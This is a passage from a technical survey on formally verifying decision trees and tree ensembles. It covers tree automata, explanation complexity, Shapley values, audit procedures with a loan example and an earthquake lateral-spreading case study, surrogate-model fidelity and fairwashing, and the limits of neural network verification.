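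Klarlund and colleagues report times for twelve formulas on a 296 MHz workstation, ranging from 0.4 to 140 seconds. Three of the formulas concern trees:

| Application | Size of formula | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a C program that deletes a node from a search tree | 19 KB | 30 s | 5 MB |
| Grammar of HTML 3.0 with ten formulas about its trees | 39 KB | 137 s | 208 MB |
| Part of a linguistic theory | 14 KB | 136 s | 518 MB |

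The shortest of these formulas needed the most memory, so the length of a formula is a poor guide to its cost.

Much of MONA's speed comes from storing the tables as binary decision diagrams. With k variables, a node can carry any of $2^k$ combinations of marks, and a plain table needs an entry for each. For one hardware formula, Klarlund and colleagues calculate that plain tables would have required about 2.8 × 10²¹ entries, whereas MONA solved it in 13 seconds using 17 megabytes. MONA also reduces the automaton to its smallest form after every step, which often takes more than half the total time but keeps the next step manageable.

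MONA could check a set of audit rules before anyone trains a tree. It decides whether a formula is true of all trees, so an auditor could use it to find out whether one rule implies another. If the first rule doesn't imply the second, MONA can return a smallest counterexample.

Another way to handle a huge automaton is to calculate its states only when an input requires them, as Courcelle and Durand do with fly-automata. A deterministic fly-automaton with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states calculates only 100 of them on a tree with 100 nodes. Fly-automata can also have unbounded counters in their states, so they can check properties that MSO can't express, such as whether a tree has more deny leaves than approve leaves. Courcelle and Durand tested their system on graph coloring and connectedness problems.

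### Questions about applicants

The age rule concerns only the tree's structure. A tree automaton can also compute the decision for one applicant, using the states "approve" and "deny". Each leaf's state is its output, and each test takes the state of the child that the applicant's result leads to.

*Languages With Decidable Learning* (Krogmeier and Madhusudan, 2023) uses automata of this kind to search for a logical expression that fits labelled examples. For each example, it builds an automaton that reads a candidate expression and accepts it if it gives the right answer. Combining these automata yields one that accepts exactly the expressions that fit every example. A standard test then finds a small expression that fits or proves that none does. Decision trees would fit this scheme too. For ten applicants, the combined automaton would need up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states, one for each pattern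 of decisions.

To prove that nobody with debt above 0.6 gets a loan, the automaton has to cover all applicants at once. It can guess which of the loan tree's 18 cells the applicant belongs to. It needs one state per cell, plus a neutral state for branches the applicant doesn't take. State c at a node means evaluation from there would approve applicants in cell c. An approving leaf allows all the cell states, and a denying leaf allows none. A test allows state c if the child on c's side allows it.

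A deterministic version keeps the set of all cells allowed at each node:

| Node | Cells that evaluation from this node would approve | Number |
|---|---|---|
| n3 | age > 25 | 9 |
| n2 | debt ≤ 0.4 and age > 25 | 3 |
| n5 | income ≤ 25 | 6 |
| n4 | debt ≤ 0.6, or income ≤ 25 | 14 |
| n1 | income ≤ 30, debt ≤ 0.4 and age > 25; or income > 30 and debt ≤ 0.6 | 6 |

None of the six cells at the root has debt above 0.6, which proves the property. The dead leaf L5 contributes cells at n5 and n4, but they disappear at n1 because only incomes above 30 go to that side. There are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible sets of cells, but a fly-automaton computes only one for each of the eleven nodes.

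With d features and k thresholds for each, the construction needs one state per cell, or

$$(k+1)^d$$

states. Ten thresholds per feature give 1,331 cells for three features and about 26 billion for ten features.

For a single tree, a program can avoid this growth by marking one leaf at a time and checking the marked path with a separate small automaton for each feature. Each automaton needs to track only its own feature's interval. This is another form of the earlier leaf-by-leaf check, and the computation required grows with the number of leaves times the number of features.

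In an ensemble, all the trees must receive the same applicant. If extra binary nodes join the trees into one, each added node can allow state c only if both of its children do. The automaton then accepts only if one cell works for every tree. The 3-SAT reduction uses one threshold per feature, so a formula with 50 variables has 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. The reduction also implies that no program can always build an equivalent automaton in polynomial time unless P = NP.

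The number of cells depends on the features and thresholds, not on the number of trees as such. An ensemble of 100 trees with 16 leaves each has 1,500 tests, which give at most 501³ cells, or about 126 million, if they are spread evenly over three features. For a fixed number of features, this bound grows only polynomially with the number of trees, as does the clique method's bound. Checking a property that depends on the total score also requires states for the partial sums.

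No published system seems to run tree automata on learned decision trees, though confirming this would take a wider literature search. Existing tools serve other purposes. *An Efficient Finite Tree Automata Library* (Lengál, 2010), for example, describes software for formal verification methods that represent sets of system states as sets of trees. The practical need for automata on learned trees may also be small, because a short program can check a single structural rule directly, and the methods from the earlier sections handle questions about applicants without listing every cell. Automata would be most useful to an auditor who has many structural rules and wants to combine or compare them.

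### From trees to circuits

The automaton method also works on graphs that resemble trees closely enough. *Algorithmic Meta-Theorems* (Kreutzer, 2009) surveys results of this kind, beginning with Bruno Courcelle's theorem that every problem definable in MSO can be solved efficiently on graphs of bounded tree-width.

Tree-width measures how far a graph is from being a tree. To find it, one covers the graph with overlapping groups of nodes and arranges the groups in a tree. Both ends of every edge must share a group, and the groups that contain a given node must be connected in the tree. The width of an arrangement is the size of its largest group minus one, and the tree-width is the smallest width possible. A tree has tree-width 1, because each group needs only the two ends of one edge. An automaton can run on the arrangement of groups and store the information it needs about the current group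 in its state.

*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations by turning a model into a Boolean circuit. The circuit has an input gate for each yes-or-no feature and gates for "and", "or", "not" and majority. A majority gate outputs 1 if at least a given number of its inputs are 1.

Their theorem uses rank-width, a relative of tree-width that can stay small even in graphs with many edges. It covers four kinds of explanation, including smallest abductive and smallest contrastive ones. For circuits with a constant number of majority gates, finding them is fixed-parameter tractable in the rank-width r. This means that the time is at most

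$$f(r)\cdot n^{c},$$

where n is the size of the circuit, c is a constant, and f can grow very quickly.

The proof expresses each kind of explanation as a formula of fixed length. A set variable A stands for the gates with the value 1, and a helper formula Consistent(A) checks every gate against its inputs. An "and" gate, for instance, must be in A exactly when all its inputs are. Let T be the set of gates that have the value 1 for the applicant, and let o be the output gate. Slightly simplified, a set S of input gates guarantees the decision if

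$$\forall A\,\big[\text{Consistent}(A) \wedge A \cap S = T \cap S \;\rightarrow\; (o \in A \leftrightarrow o \in T)\big].$$

Plain MSO can't count the inputs of a majority gate, so Ordyniak and colleagues use an extension that can compare the size of a set with a number. An existing algorithm for this extension then finds the smallest S that satisfies the formula.

### What the theorem implies for trees and ensembles

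The circuit for a decision tree needs one "and" gate for each leaf of the class with fewer leaves, and one "or" gate to combine them. The Boolean loan tree has two approving leaves and more denying ones, so its circuit has two "and" gates. One checks for low income, debt up to 0.4 and age above 25, and the other checks for high income and debt up to 0.6. Reversing the output requires a "not" gate, although the paper prints "or" here.

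Removing the "and" gates leaves only gates without cycles between them, so the whole circuit has a tree-width of at most the number of "and" gates plus one. If M is the number of leaves in the rarer class, Ordyniak and colleagues get a rank-width of at most

$$3 \cdot 2^{M},$$

which is 12 for the loan tree. Finding a smallest abductive explanation is NP-hard for trees in general, but the theorem makes it tractable for trees with few approving leaves or few denying ones.

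For an ensemble that takes a majority vote, a single majority gate combines the circuits of the individual trees, and M is then the sum over all trees. Because the trees share input gates, the combined circuit can be far less tree-like than the individual circuits.

| Model | A minimal abductive explanation | A smallest abductive explanation | A smallest contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
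| One tree | polynomial | NP-hard | polynomial |
| A fixed number of trees | polynomial, but the exponent can grow with the number | NP-hard | polynomial, but the exponent can grow with the number |
| Any number of trees, each of bounded size | coNP-hard | coNP-hard | NP-hard |
| Few trees, each with few leaves in one class | fixed-parameter tractable | fixed-parameter tractable | fixed-parameter tractable |

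Limiting only the size of the trees doesn't help, just as trees of depth 3 were enough for the 3-SAT reduction.

The theorem shows what makes explanations hard to find, but it doesn't give a practical algorithm. For 25 trees with eight leaves in each class, M is 200 and the bound on the rank-width is about 5 × 10⁶⁰. The true rank-width is much smaller, since it can't exceed the number of gates, but the running time can still contain a tower of exponentials with the rank-width at the top. The theorem also assumes yes-or-no features and trees with equal votes, so it doesn't directly cover boosted ensembles. Ordyniak and colleagues leave open whether their algorithms for ensembles extend to more than two classes.

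### Automata that read the applicant

The automata described so far take a decision tree as input and check it. In recent work on explanations, "automaton" often refers instead to the model itself, which takes an applicant's feature values as input, one after another like the letters of a word, and calculates an output.

The loan tree becomes such an automaton with six states if it reads income, then debt, then age. For the 22-year-old with an income of 28 and debt of 0.3, the automaton moves from "start" to "low income", then to "depends on age", and then to "deny". The other two states are "high income" and "approve".

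*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) uses weighted automata, which output numbers. They have a start vector α, an end vector β, and a matrix $A_\sigma$ for each letter σ. The output for the word σ₁…σ_d is

$$\alpha^{\top} A_{\sigma_1} A_{\sigma_2} \cdots A_{\sigma_d}\, \beta.$$

A tree ensemble can be written as a weighted automaton without a large increase in size. Each leaf gets its own chain of states, which checks the features one by one and adds the leaf's score if they all match. One automaton can hold the chains for all the trees because it adds up the results of all its runs.

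The purpose of this conversion is to calculate Shapley values, which divide a model's output for one applicant among the features. Let V(S) be the average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the population. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\big].$$

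The approved applicant with an income of 20, debt of 0.3 and an age of 40 shows how these values differ from abductive explanations. Suppose the features are independent, 30% of applicants have an income of at most 30, 40% have debt of at most 0.4, 60% have debt of at most 0.6, and 80% are over 25. On average, the tree then approves 51.6% of applicants. The Shapley values divide the remaining 48.4 percentage points:

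| Feature | Shapley value | Role in abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | +0.498 | in every one |
| Income | −0.112 | in none |
| Age | +0.098 | in every one |

Income has a larger effect than age by this measure, although debt and age alone guarantee the approval. The low income counts against the applicant because it lowers the chance of approval when the other features are unknown. A Shapley value is an average over a population, so it can't replace a proof about the individual decision.

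For ensembles, averages are also easier to compute than guarantees. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a program can calculate Shapley values for each tree's score separately and add them up. Adding up each tree's highest score doesn't necessarily give the highest possible total, because different trees may reach their highest scores for different applicants. This is why computing Shapley values for an ensemble's total score can be tractable while proving a limit on the same score is NP-hard.

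The calculation for the loan tree assumed independent features, but income and debt are often related. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (2024) proves that Shapley values remain tractable for weighted automata and decision trees under the weaker assumption that the features form a Markov chain. In such a chain, each feature depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it.

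*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) extends the exact calculation to a wider range of distributions, for both decision trees and tree ensembles, and shows that it runs well in parallel. It uses tensor trains, which are chains of number tables similar to the matrix products above. Processors can multiply neighboring pairs of tables at the same time, then do the same with the results, so a chain of 1,000 tables takes only ten rounds.

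Abductive and contrastive explanations also exist for automata that read words. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) defines them as minimal sets of letters to keep or to change, respectively. In one example, an automaton accepts the word "bbbbb" and reaches an accepting state after two letters. Those two letters explain the result, but so does the third letter alone, because the automaton accepts every five-letter word with a "b" in that position. The letters read on the way to an accepting state, like the tests on a decision tree's path, may therefore not be the shortest explanation. Cuartas Granada and colleagues also prove that for some languages, every deterministic automaton needs at least 2ⁿ states, while minimal explanations have at most a fixed number of letters.

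## Using these checks in an interpretability audit

An interpretability auditor works out how a model reaches its decisions and whether they meet stated requirements. The auditor can read a small tree directly, but formal checks help where reading is slow or misleading, as it can be even for the eleven-node loan tree.

### An audit of the loan tree

An audit of the loan tree could take six steps:

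1. Fix the exact model file, including the code that prepares the inputs.
2. Write down the requirements and the range of inputs they cover.
3. Check rules about the tree's structure with a tree automaton.
4. Check rules about its decisions with leaf boxes, or with a solver if the model is an ensemble.
5. Compute explanations for disputed decisions.
6. Report every proof and counterexample in enough detail for others to repeat the check.

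An auditor needs a fixed model file because a proof covers only one version of a model. If the lender retrains the tree and the age threshold moves from 25 to 23, the old proofs no longer apply. To identify the version, the auditor can record the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. The auditor also needs to know the file format's conventions. The loan tree sends an income of exactly 30 down the "yes" branch, but XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting, tests whether a value is strictly below the threshold. XGBoost also adds a constant to every score and stores it separately from the exported trees, so an auditor who overlooks it will analyze a different model.

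Suppose the auditor writes five requirements for applicants aged 18 or over:

| Requirement | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Every age test lies below a debt test | holds | the automaton accepts the tree |
| Every leaf is reachable | fails | L5 requires an income above 30 and at most 25 |
| Nobody with debt above 0.6 gets a loan | holds | no reachable approving leaf allows such debt |
| A higher income never turns an approval into a denial | holds | none of the six pairs of leaves violates it |
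| Age never changes a decision | fails | with an income of 28 and debt of 0.3, the tree denies at 22 and approves at 40 |

Someone reading the tree would quickly find the age test but could easily misjudge the high-debt rule, because L5 is an approving leaf below "debt > 0.6". Checking the income rule requires comparing leaves on different branches, which a reader can manage for six pairs but not for a tree with hundreds of leaves. The automaton adds little for a tree this small, and its result concerns only the order of the tests, not who gets a loan.

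The 22-year-old with an income of 28 and debt of 0.3 may dispute the denial. Their path tests all three features, but income and age alone guarantee the result, so advising them to pay off debt would be useless. They would get the loan if their income were above 30 or they were over 25. Because age appears in the only abductive explanation, the lender has to justify using it.

Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running it through the deployed program, but relying on a proof requires trusting the verifier that produced it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. For a single tree, the auditor can publish the leaf boxes with the reason each one complies, and a short independent program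 can check that list.

Some of these steps are better established than others. Recording file versions is ordinary software practice, and researchers have used solvers to check user-written requirements on tree models since at least 2019. Formal explanations are still mostly a research tool, and the automaton step is only a proposal.

### A real case: ground movement in earthquakes

Lateral spreading occurs when an earthquake makes wet ground slide sideways toward an open edge such as a riverbank. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Krishna Kumar checked models trained on 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake in New Zealand. The models use a site's groundwater depth, slope, distance to the nearest open edge, and peak ground acceleration to predict whether it spreads. Peak ground acceleration measures the strength of shaking in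 units of g, the acceleration of gravity.

Kumar wrote four specifications:

- A: The model never predicts spreading where groundwater is deeper than 5 m.
- B: Stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- C: The model never predicts spreading at sites more than 2.5 km from an open edge with shaking below 0.35 g.
- D: The same as C, but only for ground with a slope below 0.1%.

Any model that satisfies C also satisfies D. Kumar included D to see whether a violation of C persists on flat ground, where spreading is least plausible.

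The study covers XGBoost models with 100 trees of depth 5 and explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which add up scores from one table per feature and one per selected pair of features. Some versions have monotone constraints, which allow the score to move in only one direction as a feature increases.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | fails | fails | fails | fails | 82.5% |
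| XGBoost, monotone in three features | fails | holds | fails | fails | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | fails | fails | fails | fails | 80.1% |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | fails | holds | fails | fails | 70.5% |
| EBM, monotone in all four features | fails | holds | holds | holds | 67.2% |

None of the five models satisfies all four specifications. The fully constrained EBM comes closest, but it violates specification A at a groundwater depth of 5.003 m, where it predicts a 50.3% probability of spreading. Constraints reduce the EBM's accuracy by 12.9 percentage points and XGBoost's by 13.2. These losses are large given that 58% of the sites did not spread, so a useless model that always predicts "no spreading" would be about 58% accurate and satisfy all four specifications.

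Kumar also compared 33 model variants and concluded that none combined accuracy above 80% with full compliance. However, that comparison measured only specification B, on 120 sampled site profiles per model. The formal proofs cover only the models in the table.

### Checking monotonicity tree by tree

Proving specification B for the monotone XGBoost model took 480 seconds with two copies of the ensemble in one formula. Kumar found a much faster proof by using the fact that the ensemble's score is a sum:

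$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{m=1}^{100} g_m(x).$$

Here $g_m$ is the score from tree $m$ and $\beta_0$ is the constant that XGBoost stores separately. If no tree's score falls as shaking increases, the sum of the scores can't fall either. The solver checked each of the 100 trees, and all of them passed. The whole proof took 0.6 seconds.

An ensemble can be monotone even if one of its trees isn't. In the three-tree loan ensemble, tree C's score drops by 2 when income passes 25. If C tested income at 30 instead, that drop would always coincide with tree A's rise of 3, so the total would never fall, but tree-by-tree checking would still flag C. Tree-by-tree checking suits models with monotone constraints because the training program applies the constraints while it builds each tree.

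### What the counterexamples revealed

For the unconstrained XGBoost model, the solver found a violation of C in 0.19 seconds. A grid search over 1.6 billion inputs took 184 seconds and found none. The violations lie at distances between 2.500 and 2.505 km and slopes below 0.05%, a region too narrow for the grid to sample. Testing can therefore miss a fault, though this one may not matter much in practice because it occupies a strip five meters wide next to a threshold that Kumar chose.

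The violations of A are more serious. The same model gives a 91% probability of spreading at a site with groundwater at 5.65 m, and it violates A at every half-meter threshold from 3 to 6 m. SHAP, a common tool for calculating Shapley values, ranks groundwater last among the four features for that site. An engineer who saw the high scores for distance, shaking and slope might find the prediction reasonable. The ranking correctly shows that groundwater has little effect on the prediction, but only someone who knows the groundwater rule would recognize this as the fault.

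### Silas, an earlier design

Silas, the tree-learning tool by Bride and colleagues, already had a Model Audit module in 2019. Users supply one condition that must hold whenever the model gives a positive prediction and another for negative predictions. For example, the loan rule becomes "every approved applicant has debt of at most 0.6". Silas checks each tree separately, which is sound with two classes because an ensemble can approve an applicant only if at least one tree favors approval.

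This reasoning fails with three classes. Suppose one tree gives "approve" 0.5, "refer" 0.4 and "deny" 0.1, and another gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Averaging the two gives "refer" the highest score, 0.4, although neither tree would choose it. The ensemble can therefore violate a condition on referrals that both trees satisfy. Bride and colleagues state that their method is unsound for more than two classes.

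One case study uses data on used cars at auction. In a hypothetical scenario, a manufacturer has recalled one car model from a certain year, and the user wants a guarantee that the classifier never recommends it. Checking 1,000 trees with depths of up to 32 took less than 20 minutes. The specification format can't express monotonicity, because each condition concerns only one input.

If a model fails a check, Silas can train a new one that is guaranteed to meet the specification. It removes training examples that contradict the specification and builds each tree from a template that enforces it. This approach would suit specifications A, C and D in the earthquake study, which monotone constraints can't guarantee. Kumar mentions a similar idea, limiting the output after training, but didn't test it.

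Such a limit could make the monotone XGBoost model satisfy all four specifications. It would cap the score at zero wherever A or C rules out a prediction of spreading. The cap for A applies at every strength of shaking, and the cap for C lowers scores only where shaking is weak, so neither would break B. But the caps would not correct similar predictions just outside these regions, such as at a groundwater depth of 4.99 m.

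### When the tree is only a surrogate

Auditors often can't check the original model directly, so they check a surrogate tree instead. The usual measure of how well a surrogate c imitates the original model b is fidelity, which Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define as the share of inputs in a set X on which the two agree:

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[c(x) = b(x)].$$

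Suppose a lender uses a neural network and offers the loan tree as its surrogate. In a test on 10,000 applicants, the two agree on 9,800, so fidelity is 98%. The tree provably never approves anyone with debt above 0.6. But the other 200 applicants all have income above 30 and debt above 0.6, and the network approves them. The network violates the property in all 200 cases, which the proof doesn't rule out because it applies only to the tree.

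If 400 of the applicants fall into L6, the network breaks the rule for half of them. *ReasonX* (2026) estimates fidelity separately for each leaf, which would reveal the problem here because fidelity is 50% in L6 and 100% in every other leaf. But an average over a leaf can still hide a smaller region where the models disagree.

Because the tree is proven to obey the rule, the network can break it only where the two disagree, so at most 2% of these 10,000 decisions can be violations. That bound doesn't cover applicants outside the test. Rules that compare two inputs are even harder to check, because one of the inputs may be a hypothetical applicant. The network could agree with the tree on every real applicant and still deny an approved applicant if their income were higher.

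A company could also choose a misleading surrogate on purpose. Aïvodji and colleagues built a program that searches for simple rule lists that imitate a model but look fairer. They tried it on a random forest that predicts high income, whose rate of positive predictions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. One rule list agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people but had a gap of 5.8 points. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) extended the tests to four datasets and found surrogates that had less than half the original model's unfairness and agreed with it on more than 92%, 96%, 81% and 90% of cases.

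Averages of numerical differences have the same weakness, because they don't limit how wrong a surrogate can be for a single patient. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built surrogates for 32 medical models using only queries. The surrogates' log-odds, a logarithmic measure of predicted risk, differed from the originals by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for a human analyst's surrogates. For neural networks, the language model's average difference was 0.269.

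A surrogate can make the same decisions as the original model for different reasons. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares language models and finds that two models can agree in their predictions but differ in which parts of the input matter. An auditor who uses a surrogate for explanations therefore has to test whether its explanations match the original model's as well.

### Closing the surrogate gap

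One remedy is to prove that the models agree, at least in the region a rule covers. For the debt rule, a solver would search for an applicant with debt above 0.6 whom the tree denies and the network approves. But if the solver can handle the network, it can check the rule on the network directly, without the surrogate. Proving agreement is worthwhile when the auditor has many rules to check, because the computationally demanding comparison has to succeed only once.

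For ensembles, an auditor can sometimes remove the disagreement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work by Vidal and Schiffer, who convert an ensemble into the smallest single tree that computes exactly the same function, so proofs about the tree apply to the ensemble. However, finding that tree is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether a given tree matches an ensemble. The exact conversion of neural networks described earlier also works only for small problems.

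The simplest remedy is to deploy the tree itself. The lender then has to accept the tree's accuracy, but the proofs apply to the model that makes the decisions. A deployed tree should probably learn from real repayment records instead of the network's outputs. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) studied models that predict numbers and found that surrogates with high fidelity sometimes predicted worse than simple linear models trained directly on the data. Imitating a network makes more sense for control tasks such as Pong, where no records of correct actions exist.

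### What a proof can leave out

A proof covers only the written requirements. The model that always predicts "no spreading" satisfies Kumar's specifications but isn't useful, and the loan tree can satisfy every rule about single decisions while repeated loans increase a customer's debt. Similarly, a tree policy can behave unsafely despite a high return. Kumar points out that the guarantee covers the model and not the physical system, so even a fully compliant model can mispredict how the ground behaves.

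Proxies are a common reason that a requirement misses the harm. Suppose the lender replaces the test "age ≤ 25" with "years of credit history ≤ 7". The new tree never uses age, so a checker can prove that changing only an applicant's age never alters the decision. But someone who first borrowed at 18 has at most seven years of credit history at 25, so most young applicants get the same decision as before. To detect this, the auditor has to compare approval rates between age groups in data on real applicants.

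Rounding can make the deployed program behave differently from the model in the proof. The loan tree approves an applicant with an income of 40 and debt of exactly 0.6. But if the program stores the debt as a 32-bit number, the value becomes about 0.60000002. This is slightly larger than a threshold of 0.6 stored with 64 bits, so the program denies the loan. Kumar avoided such mismatches by converting both inputs and thresholds to 32-bit numbers before the check, then confirming each counterexample on the actual XGBoost model.

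Neural networks are more vulnerable to rounding differences than single trees because they add and multiply many rounded numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that behave differently depending on the order and precision of these calculations, and could mislead every verifier they tested this way. A single tree with fixed outputs only makes comparisons, so matching the number formats is enough to avoid the problem. Ensembles also add scores, so the order of addition matters too.

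Some counterexamples describe inputs that may never occur. For example, only four training sites fall in the region covered by specification C, and none of them spread. An auditor can restrict the search to realistic inputs, but then the proof no longer covers the excluded ones, and models often behave worst where they had little data. An audit is more informative if it reports the counterexample with the number of real records near it, or the share of inputs with violations, measured as described earlier.

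A model can also be verifiable without being understandable. Silas can verify 1,000 deep trees that nobody could read in full. Verification covers only the requirements the auditor specified, whereas someone reading a small tree might notice a strange rule the auditor hadn't thought to check for. A tree small enough to read is therefore still useful in an interpretability audit, even when a solver could handle a much larger one.

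### How far the methods reach for large neural networks

Verifiers for neural networks have improved considerably, and an annual competition tests how many problems they can solve. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part and that the main track had 16 sets of problems. In 2026, the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. The organizers and participants choose the problems, so this isn't a success rate for neural networks in general.

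The largest network in the 2026 competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the numbers a network learns in training. Only 18 problems used it, and they concerned small changes to particular images. Ladner and colleagues also include two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as large language models. These had just 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their designers kept them small so they could be verified.

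Most of the problems concern robustness near a given input, and even these can be hard. When one team ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for six image classifiers, about 5% remained unsolved after 1,000 seconds each. A few problem sets include monotonicity, which compares two inputs. The original problem format could not directly describe several runs of the same network, but a version released in 2026 can. One new set in that format concerns monotonicity in small five-input networks for aircraft collision avoidance. For networks that control a system over time, Marzari and colleagues report that checks of single decisions are the most mature, while checks of whole runs scale poorly.

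Large language models have billions of parameters, far more than any network in the competition. One set of problems does concern text, including whether a chatbot recognizes when someone asks if it is a robot. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifier checks only this classifier. Its proofs cover boxes of numbers around known sentences and their rephrasings, but the language model may place a new rephrasing outside those boxes.
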